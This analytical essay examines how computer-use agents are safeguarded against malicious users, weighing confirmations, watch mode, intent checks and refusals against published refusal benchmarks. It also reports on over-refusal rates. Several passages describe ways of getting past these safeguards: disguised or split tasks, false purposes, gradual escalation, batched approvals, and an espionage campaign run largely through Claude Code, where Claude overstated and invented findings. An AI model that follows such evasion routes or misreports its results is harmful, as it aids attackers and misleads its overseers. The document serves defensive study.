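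*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems in which one agent gives tasks to others, and states the guarantee that the full set of possible steps is "determined only by the original user instruction and other trusted information". Untrusted content can still influence which planned branch the system takes. For example, the manager might tell the agent to book the courier if the price is under €10 and to write to her otherwise. The courier could lie about the price to get the booking, but could not make the agent send the staff list, because no branch of the plan includes that.

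This is a strong guarantee against a malicious website. It also means that if the plan itself is harmful, nothing the agent reads can add a step to prevent the harm. Suppose the employee had written "Please do not give out my address" next to her name in the spreadsheet. Defences against injection are meant to stop the agent from following instructions in content like this. In a CaMeL system, the planning model would never see the note. Chrome's main model does see page content and could still decline the task, but the refusal would come from that model, not the critic.

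Pogorelec reports that Claude Duet's intent check runs outside the model performing the task so that instructions hidden in web pages cannot influence it. The check still depends on the user, however. When the user tells Duet to send health or financial details, that instruction may also serve as consent.

OpenAI also has a separate reviewer that checks actions before dots take them. OpenAI tested whether that reviewer could detect a missing permission. In the manager's case, no permission is missing, because she told the agent to send the file and whom to send it to.

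Auto-review, OpenAI's check on the actions of its programming agent Codex, weighs the user's intent alongside the agent's environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In OpenAI's tests, it blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. But it also approves "nominally risky actions" when the user explicitly requests them. The phrase suggests actions that only appear dangerous, so auto-review would not necessarily approve anything a user requests, but an explicit request does count in favour of the action.

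The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also checks for inherently dangerous actions, such as destructive or irreversible ones. But after a block, Claude may ask the user to approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Honest users need a way to continue when the classifier blocks them by mistake, but malicious users can use the same process to approve harmful actions.

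There is a good reason to defer to the user this much. A programmer who wants to delete an old database usually has the right to, and an agent that overruled that decision would be infuriating. The user's consent is normally enough when only the user would be harmed, but not when the damage falls on someone else, and an intent check has no way to obtain that person's consent.

An intent check handles some of the hard cases worse than a confirmation does. The man who quarrelled with his sister may change his mind when a confirmation shows him the finished post, but an intent check would compare the post with what he typed in anger and let it through. A confirmation gave the deceived employee a chance to notice the dangerous step, but an automated check would find that the step was part of the employee's instructions. Anthropic makes this point about its own defences, which "anchor on user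 intent", so a classifier detects nothing unusual if the user types the instruction.

Intent checks make misuse somewhat harder for a user who lies to the agent, because the lie has to cover every step. Suppose a user expects the model to refuse to break into a neighbour's email account, and so claims to need help with their own forgotten password. If the agent then opens the neighbour's account, the action no longer fits the story, and an intent check that can see whose account it is might stop it. A story that covers every step is easy to invent for a single harmful email. The manager only has to call the stranger her accountant, and the agent and the check may have no way to find out that he isn't. It is harder for a long task on many websites, although the user can usually add new instructions along the way.

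### How OpenAI matched safeguards to risks

OpenAI's own documents largely fit the argument. In the original card for Operator, OpenAI discusses confirmations under model mistakes. Against harmful tasks it relies on usage policies, a model trained to refuse, blocked websites, and automated and human review after release. Two later documents from 2025 contain tables that match each risk with its safeguards:

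| Risk | o3 Operator, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a harmful task | Safety training, including training on harms specific to agents; human and automated monitoring for deception and fraud; rate limits | Safety training; watch mode |
| A website injects instructions | Training; injection monitor; confirmations; watch mode | Training; monitors and filters; confirmations; watch mode; network restrictions; memory switched off |
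| The agent makes a mistake | Confirmations; watch mode; refusal of the riskiest tasks | Confirmations; watch mode |

For o3 Operator, OpenAI lists both confirmations and watch mode as safeguards against mistakes and prompt injections, since the user has a reason to object to those. It lists neither against harmful tasks. The safeguards it does list against harmful tasks can all work without the user's cooperation. The model can refuse, a reviewer can spot fraud, and a rate limit can slow large-scale abuse by capping how much a user can do in a given time.

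Two months later, OpenAI again left confirmations out of the safeguards against harmful tasks for ChatGPT agent, but included watch mode. The card gives no reason. The "Watch mode" headings in the parts on harmful tasks and mistakes have no text under them, so OpenAI may have thought that the description in the part on prompt injections was enough. Watch mode is described there as a way to make the user supervise the agent, which does not stop a user who approves of what the agent is doing.

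OpenAI may instead have expected watch mode to deter some users or slow large-scale abuse, because it forces someone to stay at the screen. Watch mode could also help with users who stumble into a forbidden task, since the category covers "harmful or disallowed" requests, not only malicious ones. Or the entry may just be loosely edited.

The tables are summaries, so a missing entry is weak evidence. For example, the table for ChatGPT agent does not list monitoring or blocked websites as safeguards against harmful tasks, but the text of the same card describes both. The absence of confirmations is stronger evidence because it is consistent. In all three documents, OpenAI presents confirmations as protection against mistakes or injections and never lists them among the safeguards against users who request harmful tasks.

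## What these safeguards cost, and give, a malicious user

A confirmation takes a few seconds of the manager's time and requires her to be there to click, even though it won't change her mind about the staff list. This hardly matters for one email, but someone who wants an agent to send a million would have to approve each one or pay other people to do it. Confirmations can therefore limit the scale of misuse even if every malicious user says yes. This is the best reply to the argument that users' own approval can't stop them, and it is partly right. How far it holds depends mainly on how much each approved action earns.

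### The price of an approval

Assume that an approval takes five seconds and that the person who clicks earns $5 an hour. The cost in dollars is

$$5 \times \frac{5}{3600} \approx 0.0069$$

or about 0.7 cents.

For email spam, 0.7 cents is a lot compared with what one email earns. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured those earnings by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The researchers changed the links in some of Storm's pharmacy advertisements so that they led to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, Storm's machines received orders to send 347,590,389 of these emails. The copied shop had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to check out. The site took no payments, but the researchers counted each attempt as a sale, which would have brought in $2,731.88 in total.

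Having a person approve each email would have taken about 480,000 hours, or about 240 years of full-time work, and cost about $2.4 million, almost 900 times the revenue. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, but the ratio would be the same for a larger campaign because approval costs and revenue would grow in proportion.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their sales rate to other campaigns, and this one involved no AI agent. But even if the emails had sold a hundred times as much, the approvals would still have cost almost nine times the revenue. The researchers also thought that spammers' margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt them. Sending the emails would have cost more than $25,000 at market rates, so they suspected that the campaign was profitable only because Storm's operators were advertising their own pharmacy business.

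Other schemes can absorb the cost easily. Leaving aside other expenses, a scheme makes money despite the approvals if

$$p \times v > n \times c$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $v$ is what a success earns, $n$ is the number of approvals per attempt and $c$ is the cost of each approval. The pharmacy orders were worth about $98 each, so with one approval per email the spammers would have needed a sale for every 14,000 emails. They got one for every 12 million. A fraud that earns $300 per victim needs only one success in 43,000 attempts.

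Suppose a fraudster approves 1,000 messages and one recipient loses $300. The approvals take 83 minutes and cost about $7. Even if each message required 20 approvals, the approvals would cost $139, less than half of the $300 taken.

Many harmful actions don't need scale or profit. The manager can approve her email in five seconds, and the café owner can approve ten fake reviews in less than a minute.

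Honest users may spend more effort on each confirmation than malicious users do. An honest user has to read the email to catch a wrong recipient, while a malicious user who doesn't care about occasional mistakes can approve it without reading.

### What people charge for a few seconds of attention

Criminals have bought people's attention for much less than $5 an hour. The best evidence comes from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles (such as distorted letters) that websites use to tell people from software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied companies that pay people to solve these puzzles for customers. They bought solutions from eight services and signed up as workers for two. The cheapest services charged $1 per 1,000 solutions, of which the worker received between 50 cents and a dollar. The median answer arrived in 14 seconds. Three years earlier, workers could earn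 as much as $10 per 1,000.

Later prices are similar. F5, a security company, tried working for a CAPTCHA-solving service and earned about $0.0004 per solution, or 24 cents an hour at six seconds each. *6 Best CAPTCHA Solving Services for Web Scraping* (Karatas, updated December 2025) lists prices mostly between about $0.60 and $2 per 1,000 solutions. These newer prices reflect the cost of human attention less well, because software now does some of the work. According to AIMultiple, which published the comparison, one of the services began with a large network of human solvers and has since invested in AI.

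At a wage of 24 cents an hour, a five-second approval costs about 0.03 cents. Approving every email in the pharmacy campaign would then cost about $116,000, or 42 times the revenue, so individual approvals would make this kind of spam unprofitable even at very low wages.

Motoyama and colleagues argue that CAPTCHAs are an economic obstacle rather than a technical one. A CAPTCHA reduces an attacker's profit by the price of having it solved, which deters schemes that earn less than that. It also lets a website save its more expensive checks for suspicious cases. Google, for example, asked for verification by text message after signs of bulk registration, such as several sign-ups from the same internet address. Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, then became hard to buy at any price. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it supports the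 idea that a cheap obstacle can be useful as part of a larger defence.

Someone hired to click through confirmation prompts may see the fraudulent message and could report it, whereas a hired CAPTCHA solver sees only a puzzle. A criminal may therefore have to pay more for someone trustworthy, or do the clicking personally. But unlike a CAPTCHA, which is meant to be hard for software, an ordinary approval button does not test whether a person clicked it. A product can add such a test, as ChatGPT Wallet does by requiring a face scan for each purchase.

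### One approval for many actions

This calculation assumes a separate approval for each email. If one approval covers a batch, the cost per email falls in proportion. Motoyama and colleagues describe the same effect with webmail accounts, where a spammer solves one CAPTCHA to open an account, then sends messages until the provider shuts it down. They calculate, using the revenue estimate from *Spamalytics*, that a spammer who buys CAPTCHAs at $1 per 1,000 recovers the cost of one after about 100 messages.

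The table shows how batching would affect the pharmacy campaign, again assuming five seconds per approval and $5 an hour. Revenue is $2,732 in every row.

| Emails per approval | Approvals needed | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 347.6 million | 483,000 hours | $2.4 million |
| 100 | 3.5 million | 4,830 hours | $24,100 |
| 1,000 | 348,000 | 483 hours | $2,414 |
| 10,000 | 34,800 | 48 hours | $241 |

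The approvals cost less than the revenue once each approval covers about 900 emails. If each covered 10,000, one person could click through them all in little more than a working week.

Computer-use agents already ask users to confirm some actions in batches. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator asked once before deleting every email under a label. This is convenient for an honest user, but 1,000 different emails are hard to check in one prompt, so a large batch weakens both the protection against mistakes and the obstacle to misuse. A setting that allows an action without further prompts removes both.

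More frequent prompts would stop only the least profitable schemes, and they would add to honest users' approval fatigue. Separate approvals make the most sense for actions that honest users rarely take in bulk. For example, Claude Duet requires separate approval for every payment and every new account, which inconveniences a fraudster who wants 500 accounts far more than a customer who wants one.

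### Watch mode as a brake on unattended abuse

Watch mode takes up much more of a malicious user's time than confirmations do, and batching doesn't reduce that time. A user can answer a confirmation and leave, but if they leave during watch mode, the agent waits until they return.

Suppose a fraudster runs 50 agents for eight hours a day, and each agent asks for approval 12 times an hour. One person can give all 4,800 approvals in under seven hours, for about $33. If watch mode required a person at every screen, the fraudster would have to pay 50 people a total of $2,000 a day, 60 times as much.

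More generally, if each agent asks $k$ times an hour and an approval takes $t$ seconds, one person can serve at most

$$N = \frac{3600}{k \times t}$$

agents. With 12 approvals an hour at five seconds each, $N$ is 60. Under watch mode it is about one, provided that the user has to stay on a single page.

OpenAI lists watch mode as a safeguard against harmful tasks for ChatGPT agent. When it made Operator's model available to developers, it also warned that this made possible "higher-scale misuse", such as larger volumes of automated spam or fraud.

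Watch mode, however, applies only in sensitive contexts, so an agent that posts fake reviews on an ordinary website might never trigger it. A malicious user may also try to fake the activity that keeps the agent running. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its protective measures, but this may not deter a fraudster who is already breaking other rules.

The cost of watching agents also doesn't make lucrative fraud unprofitable. In the example, watching costs $40 per agent per day, so a fraud that earns $300 per victim would cover that with one victim per agent every seven and a half days.

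Honest users have to spend just as much time supervising the agent. Someone who has to watch an agent for an hour while it sorts their inbox saves little time, even if the work is easier. A rate limit avoids this problem because nobody has to stay at the screen.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely through Claude Code. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

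The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including which data to take. Anthropic puts their involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. In one example, the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours, and in another, they spent 5 to 20 minutes while Claude worked for two to six.

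Even if a campaign had six decisions and each took 20 minutes, the operators would spend only two hours on them. That time would cost $10 at $5 an hour, or $200 for a specialist who earns $100 an hour, and neither sum would deter a state that wants another government's secrets.

The human in the loop in this operation was the attacker. The operators had built the approval points into their own system because they wanted control over what the agent did. If Anthropic had also asked for confirmation at those points, the operators would have had to approve the same actions twice.

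Watch mode would have required a person to watch the agent throughout, which would have taken 18 to 30 times as long on these stages if the short ends of Anthropic's ranges correspond to each other and the long ends do too. A state-sponsored group could probably find the extra staff, but a lone attacker with several targets might have to give up some of them.

The operators used Claude Code, a programming agent, inside a larger system they had built themselves. The case is therefore weak evidence about what someone could do with a finished browser product, where the provider controls the program that does the clicking. It does show that people can direct a large harmful operation while making very few decisions.

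Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group's research and collection programs kept running while their owners were away. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are.

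A broader sample also suggests that it matters how much an attacker can delegate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned over a year for violating its rules on cyber activity, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how they coordinate the AI's work. This supports the case for limiting unattended use, although the sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

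### What a malicious user gains

Agents make mistakes in harmful tasks too, and a confirmation prompt helps the user catch them. A careful fraudster can use the pause to fix a victim's misspelled name or a wrong account number, and might benefit as much as an equally careful honest user.

The operators of the espionage campaign needed this kind of review. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its claimed findings, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Reviewing the work at a few points let them use an agent that was too unreliable to run unsupervised.

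This is not a good reason to remove confirmations. Removing them would take an important protection from honest users but barely hinder determined attackers, who can usually inspect the agent's work anyway, as these operators did with their own system.

Takeover mode offers a different advantage, because it lets the user complete the steps that websites reserve for humans. The user can enter a password or solve a CAPTCHA, then let the agent continue. An honest customer needs this to book a flight through their own account, but a malicious user can use it to get an agent past a check meant to stop software working alone. The check only establishes that a person was present for that step, so the agent can do the rest.

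Such checks still take effort at scale, because someone has to pass each one. Anthropic describes a criminal group that used commercial CAPTCHA-solving services to create verified accounts in bulk. A fraudster who opens 500 accounts through takeover mode still has to complete the human steps 500 times or pay someone else to do it.

OpenAI's system also captures no screenshots while the user is in takeover mode, so a monitor that relies on screenshots misses what the user does in that time. Suppose a user who has stolen a neighbour's email password takes over at the login page, signs in and returns control to the agent. The next screenshot shows an open mailbox, but not how the user got the password or whether they had any right to use it.

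The gap is smaller than it may seem, because the agent does nothing during a takeover and the user could take the same steps in an ordinary browser. Later screenshots also often show the result. If the manager types the stranger's address into a draft during a takeover and then asks the agent to send it, the next screenshot will probably show the address. The email service may also record the sign-in, and the provider may keep records other than screenshots.

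Recording takeovers would close the gap, but it would expose honest users' passwords and card numbers. Duet's separate password form is a better compromise because the provider can keep recording while someone moves around a website.

### Approvals as evidence

A confirmation may also work against a malicious user, because it can leave a record of what they approved. If the agent sends the staff list without asking, the manager can say that the agent misread the address. That excuse is harder to believe if she approved a prompt that showed the stranger's address and the attached file, because her approval suggests that she knew what the agent was about to do and wanted it to happen.

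How strongly an approval suggests that the user intended harm depends on how often honest users approve harmful actions by mistake. In the earlier illustration, 80 of 100 harmful actions are errors and 20 are deliberate. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation every time and malicious users approve all 20 deliberate actions. If honest users catch 98% of the errors, they approve fewer than two, and about 93% of the approved harmful actions are deliberate. If they are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, they approve 69 of the errors, and only 22% of the approved harmful actions are deliberate. Approval fatigue therefore makes confirmations weaker evidence of intent as well as weaker protection.

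A confirmation record also reveals more about what the user knew if the prompt listed the recipient and the attachment, as Duet's card does, than if it only asked "Should I proceed?" Correcting those details is stronger evidence than approving them, so a malicious user who uses a confirmation to fix the agent's mistakes may leave the clearest proof of intent. If the agent proposes the accountant's address and the manager replaces it with the stranger's, she can hardly claim that she didn't read the prompt.

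The espionage case shows that a provider can sometimes reconstruct such decisions. Anthropic later described which steps the operators had approved, including the final choice of data to steal, and this helped to separate what people had decided from what the AI had done on its own. Whether a court would accept an approval as proof of knowledge or intent may depend on the country, the charge and the quality of the record.

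An approval also identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it. Anthropic reports that one politically motivated attacker worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that give programs access to a model. Stolen keys help the thief partly because the activity appears to come from their owner. The same problem arises with a consumer account if a thief approves purchases on a stolen laptop. A face scan makes the record more reliable because it connects the approval to a person.

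Even a perfect record does not stop the action it documents. It may deter a manager who uses her own name and fears prosecution, but it is less likely to worry a state-sponsored group in another country. Someone also has to look for the record. In the manager's case, the employee has the best reason to look, but she may never learn how the man found her address.

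## Refusals and limits that user approval cannot lift

A refusal is when the model declines a task because of what the task is, whether or not the user approves. If the agent refuses to send the staff list, the manager has nothing to approve. A confirmation prompt also stops the agent before it acts, but the manager can clear it with one click. To get past a refusal, she has to change the task or make it look different to the model.

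The earlier formula put the share of harm prevented at $q \times d$, and a malicious user keeps $d$ close to zero by approving everything. For a refusal, the formula has only one term:

$$\text{share of harm prevented} = f$$

Here $f$ is the share of harmful tasks that the model declines. A provider can raise $f$ by training the model, without the user's cooperation. A malicious user no longer makes the final decision but can still influence $f$, because the model judges the task largely from the goal, which the user writes.

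### Three forms of refusal

Some refusals depend on the model recognising that a task is harmful, which OpenAI trained Operator to do. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Operator to order two chemicals to a home address "for personal research purposes", and it answers that it can't help with transactions involving regulated substances. The stated purpose makes no difference, presumably because the law restricts such substances whatever the buyer wants them for.

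Other refusals cover a whole class of risky tasks, even when the request is harmless. Operator declined to make banking transactions, buy or sell shares, or make high-stakes decisions. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent had similar rules against gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between financial accounts. Most people who ask an agent to move money into their savings mean no harm, but a mistake could be expensive, and OpenAI discusses Operator's refusal of these tasks under model mistakes. The refusals also apply to malicious users, because the model declines without asking for approval.

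A model can also recognise a type of task more easily than a user's intention. It has to see that the task is a bank transfer, but it doesn't have to work out whether the transfer is fraudulent. Even so, Operator declined only 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse in a set of artificially generated examples.

The provider can also block websites. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent, and Operator before it, from certain sites associated with harmful or illegal activities. This block works outside the model, so a user can't get around it by persuading the model. But the provider can only block sites it knows about, and much misuse happens on sites that nobody would block. For example, the manager uses her ordinary email service, and the café owner posts her fake reviews where real customers post theirs.

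### What Claude Duet will not do even with approval

According to Pogorelec, Claude Duet is not allowed to access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. A thief with a stolen laptop could approve a purchase but could not have Duet transfer the owner's savings. The thief might buy phones and resell them instead, but this takes longer and requires a delivery address.

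Duet can usually recognise a share order or a bank transfer from what is on the screen, but it is harder to tell whether an account belongs to someone else. The prohibition is absolute, but it works only when Duet knows whose account it is in. Suppose the user who stole a neighbour's email password signs in through Duet. The mailbox may show the neighbour's name, which is a clue, but an honest user may also look after a parent's mailbox or share one with colleagues. Duet would turn these people away if it refused whenever the names differed, but if it accepted any explanation, the thief would make one up.

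Anthropic also instructs Duet never to share login credentials, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even when the user asks. If the manager's spreadsheet contained identification numbers, Duet should not send it to the stranger, or even to the accountant, who may need the numbers for payroll. But the spreadsheet contains only home addresses, and the manager's instruction to send the file may count as consent to share them. The model might still refuse if it recognised what she was doing.

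### Refusal rates in the developers' own tests

In January 2025, Operator refused 97% of tasks that involved illicit activities, 97% of prohibited transactions such as buying regulated goods, and 100% of searches for sensitive personal data. The harmful request came either at the start of the conversation or partway through. OpenAI had made the model especially cautious for its first release, which also led it to refuse more harmless requests. Operator scored 55% on a test of avoiding such refusals, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model it was built on.

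Four months later, the version based on o3 refused every task in the same three categories. OpenAI also reported that this version's rate of unnecessary refusals was 0.13, down from 0.30 for the original Operator. The earlier score of 55% would imply a rate of 0.45 for the original, so the 0.30 and 0.45 probably come from different tests. Within the second test, though, the newer model was stricter with harmful tasks and more useful for harmless ones.

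ChatGPT agent's results in July 2025 were less consistent. It refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. Both its predecessors had done better on these high-stakes tasks. OpenAI reported that the original Operator refused 92% of them and o3 Operator 98%.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, use difficult cases modelled on real conversations. They grade the agent's actions as well as its final answer, because an agent could do most of a harmful task and then apologise. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm in these cases and avoiding harmful actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the improvement includes requests to commit fraud or plan violent attacks, and Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests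 in general. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with 112 harmful computer-use tasks, covering surveillance and unauthorised data collection, the production and spread of harmful content, and large-scale abuse. A second test uses Claude Code and has 61 malicious requests, such as writing software to monitor someone secretly, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each of these requests ten times. It ran both tests without the additional safeguards that a finished product may have.

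| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 89.00% | 99.82% |

Opus 5 declined 105 of the 112 computer-use tasks on average. It declined more than Opus 4.8 mainly because it refused more requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents. Compiling such information resembles the search for an employee's new address, so Opus 5 improved where improvement was needed. It did no better than the other models on malicious coding requests.

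These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's, since each company chose its own tasks. They also describe single requests, whereas a determined user can try again. If a model refuses 93.75% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is

$$0.9375^{10} \approx 0.52$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some tasks every time and others hardly ever. Repeating the same request may therefore achieve little, but rewording it can achieve more. For this reason, OpenAI also tests its models against automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their next message. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although the attackers differed considerably from those used in its training.

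Refusals matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training on two simulated influence campaigns, one meant to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and the other to inflame divisions between groups. The model had to obtain accounts, post for several weeks and recover from platform bans. Its median scores on the hardest setting were 23.5 and 26 out of 32. Anthropic thinks a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The normal version of Opus 5 refused both tasks, so its users would have to get past the refusal to use this ability.

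### Agents that comply where chatbots refuse

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from several companies in the same way. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. Half require the agent to do something harmful on a computer, such as disabling a firewall, installing a backdoor or altering a company's revenue figures. The other half are malicious requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as writing fake news.

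Each computer task ran on an isolated machine, and a program checked whether the agent had succeeded, for instance whether the firewall was off. The researchers gave each model one attempt and simply stated the task, without trying to get around the model's safety training. In the main test, the agents typed commands into a terminal. In a second version, they worked from screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The table shows the results for five of the models on the 52 computer tasks.

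| Model | Terminal: completed | Terminal: refused | Screen: completed | Screen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 completed the fewest tasks in the terminal, but still more than 40% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only one of the 52. Newer models have replaced all five, so the figures are out of date, but they show how widely refusals differed between companies in 2025.

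The lower completion rates on the screen only partly reflect refusals. Claude 4 Sonnet completed none of the tasks there but refused only 42% of them. In many screen runs, the agents opened the wrong program and got stuck. These failures protect people only until agents get better at using computers.

Tian and colleagues also wrote harmless versions of the computer tasks with the same structure and difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of these and completed 82.7%, compared with 59.6% of the harmful ones. This suggests that most of the difference came from safety training rather than a lack of skill.

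Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 4% of the chatbot requests when run as a chatbot and 21% of the same requests when run as an agent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 10% to 44%. Tian and colleagues conclude that safety training for conversation does not carry over reliably to agents.

The agents' instructions may have caused part of this gap. The agents could return only commands or one of three codes, including FAIL for an impossible task, and the prompt included the line "don't easily say FAIL, try your best to do the task". This leaves little room to refuse and encourages the model to continue. A finished product would probably not use such a prompt, so the rates may be higher than its users would see. But a developer building their own agent could easily write a similar prompt.

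The researchers then used other models to monitor the agents for misuse. These monitors averaged only 77% accuracy, and they missed harmful computer tasks more often than harmful chatbot requests. For example, copying photographs to another folder looks like making a backup unless the monitor has evidence that the user plans to take them secretly.

### False purposes and split tasks

Users can lie to the model about the purpose of a task, just as they can to an intent check. The man who wants the employee's address could write to an agent himself and claim to be an old friend planning a surprise party. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for example by asking what a requested item is for before it starts work. An honest user can answer easily, but the question may stop a malicious user who hasn't prepared a plausible story.

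The user can also split the task into separate requests. The manager might first ask the agent to export the staff records, then to make a file with names and addresses, and later to send "the file from this morning" to an email address. Each request is ordinary office work, so a model that evaluates them separately has little reason to refuse. Even a model with all three in its context may interpret them as payroll work.

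*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,653 cases built from disguises of this kind. Each case pairs a harmful goal with steps that look legitimate by themselves. A case may resemble an ordinary debugging job, in which the agent has to repair a program that fails a check and has a file with missing parts. But the only way to complete the file is to add something harmful. Other cases present the harmful step as an audit or maintenance of old software.

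Claude Code running Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, carried out the harmful goal in 73.63% of the cases. The rate for other models in Claude Code ranged from 20.40% for Qwen2.5-72B to 82.90% for GLM-4.6. The agent program running the model also made a large difference. Kimi-K2's rate was 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. GLM-4.6's rate was higher in Claude Code (82.9%) than in OpenClaw (70.8%), so neither program was safer for every model.

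These figures are weak evidence about Anthropic's own models, because none of the reported configurations used one, even though Claude Code is Anthropic's product. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each run as harmful or not. Feng and colleagues also used Qwen3-Coder to discard cases that did not run properly, so the remaining cases may be ones that Qwen3-Coder was good at completing. A model that complied with a disguised goal might also have complied with one stated openly, so the 73.63% does not show how much the disguise helped.

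For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks in which the instructions are harmless but the situation makes following them harmful. In one type, the user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential login details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the harmful aim, the rate of harm across the models they tested dropped substantially.

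The experiment concerns honest users who don't notice a danger, so the 73.0% doesn't measure misuse. But a malicious user can type the same instructions, and an agent that forwards the login details for a careless employee will probably forward them for a thief too.

Ding and colleagues also found that the models usually refused in the first few steps and rarely later, which helps a user whose request looks harmless at the start. In systems where one model divides the work and another operates the screen, the second model receives only its own part. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 92.7% of the tasks in such a system. Even when the researchers gave it all the parts, it could not work out what the user had wanted. A product that divides tasks for efficiency may therefore hide the purpose from the model without any effort by the user.

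Requests that escalate gradually also work against newer models, though less often. In an Anthropic test, Opus 5 declined all 300 prompts that broke the company's rules on elections. In a separate test, a simulated user became more demanding during each conversation, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of 120 conversations. The two tests used different requests, so gradual escalation may not explain the whole gap.

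Opus 5 sometimes recognised the purpose of a harmless-looking piece. When a user asked for tweets from several invented people reacting to a debate, it declined because someone could use the tweets to fake public support. It had to consider what the tweets were for, since a novelist might have asked for the same thing. Connecting the pieces is much harder if the user spreads them over several conversations or accounts, which is a reason to monitor how an account behaves over time as well as what it asks in one conversation.

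### Acts that are lawful for some people

For some tasks, a model could know exactly what the user wants and still not know whether to refuse. One CUAHarm task is to crack the password of a file called "confidential_data.zip" and open it. A person who has forgotten the password to their own file would make the same request. Another task is to retrieve all the private access keys stored on a computer, which an administrator might need before replacing them. The researchers count compliance with both as harmful, but some of the "failures" in such a benchmark would be good service to an honest user.

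Security work has many cases like this. A company may hire someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, and the same actions without its permission would be a crime. That permission isn't visible to the model on the screen, so Anthropic lets security workers apply for wider access. Approval covers work on their own organisation's systems and independent bug hunting, while work for customers requires a separate application.

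A provider can also base limits on features that are more common in attackers' tasks than in honest users' tasks. Claude Opus 5 can search for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, but Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the files that run on a computer, because attackers use it more often there. Most defenders can therefore work without proving who they are. However, attackers can also study published source code, and an honest researcher may have only the compiled program.

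The manager's email doesn't have such a feature. A rule against sending addresses would stop her, but it would also stop every company that uses an outside payroll service.

### What refusals cost honest users

Over-refusal means declining a task that the model should have done. It is easy to underestimate because honest users often give up without complaining when refused, while a harmful task that the agent completed may make the news. Operator's 55% rate shows how common over-refusal can become when a provider sets out to be cautious.

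The Claude Code results make it possible to compare the two kinds of error. Suppose that 10,000 people send requests related to computer security and that 100 of them are malicious. The malicious share is an assumption. At the rates in Anthropic's test, the results would be:

| Model | Malicious requests refused (of 100) | Honest requests not completed (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 837 |
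| Claude Opus 5 | 89 | 18 |

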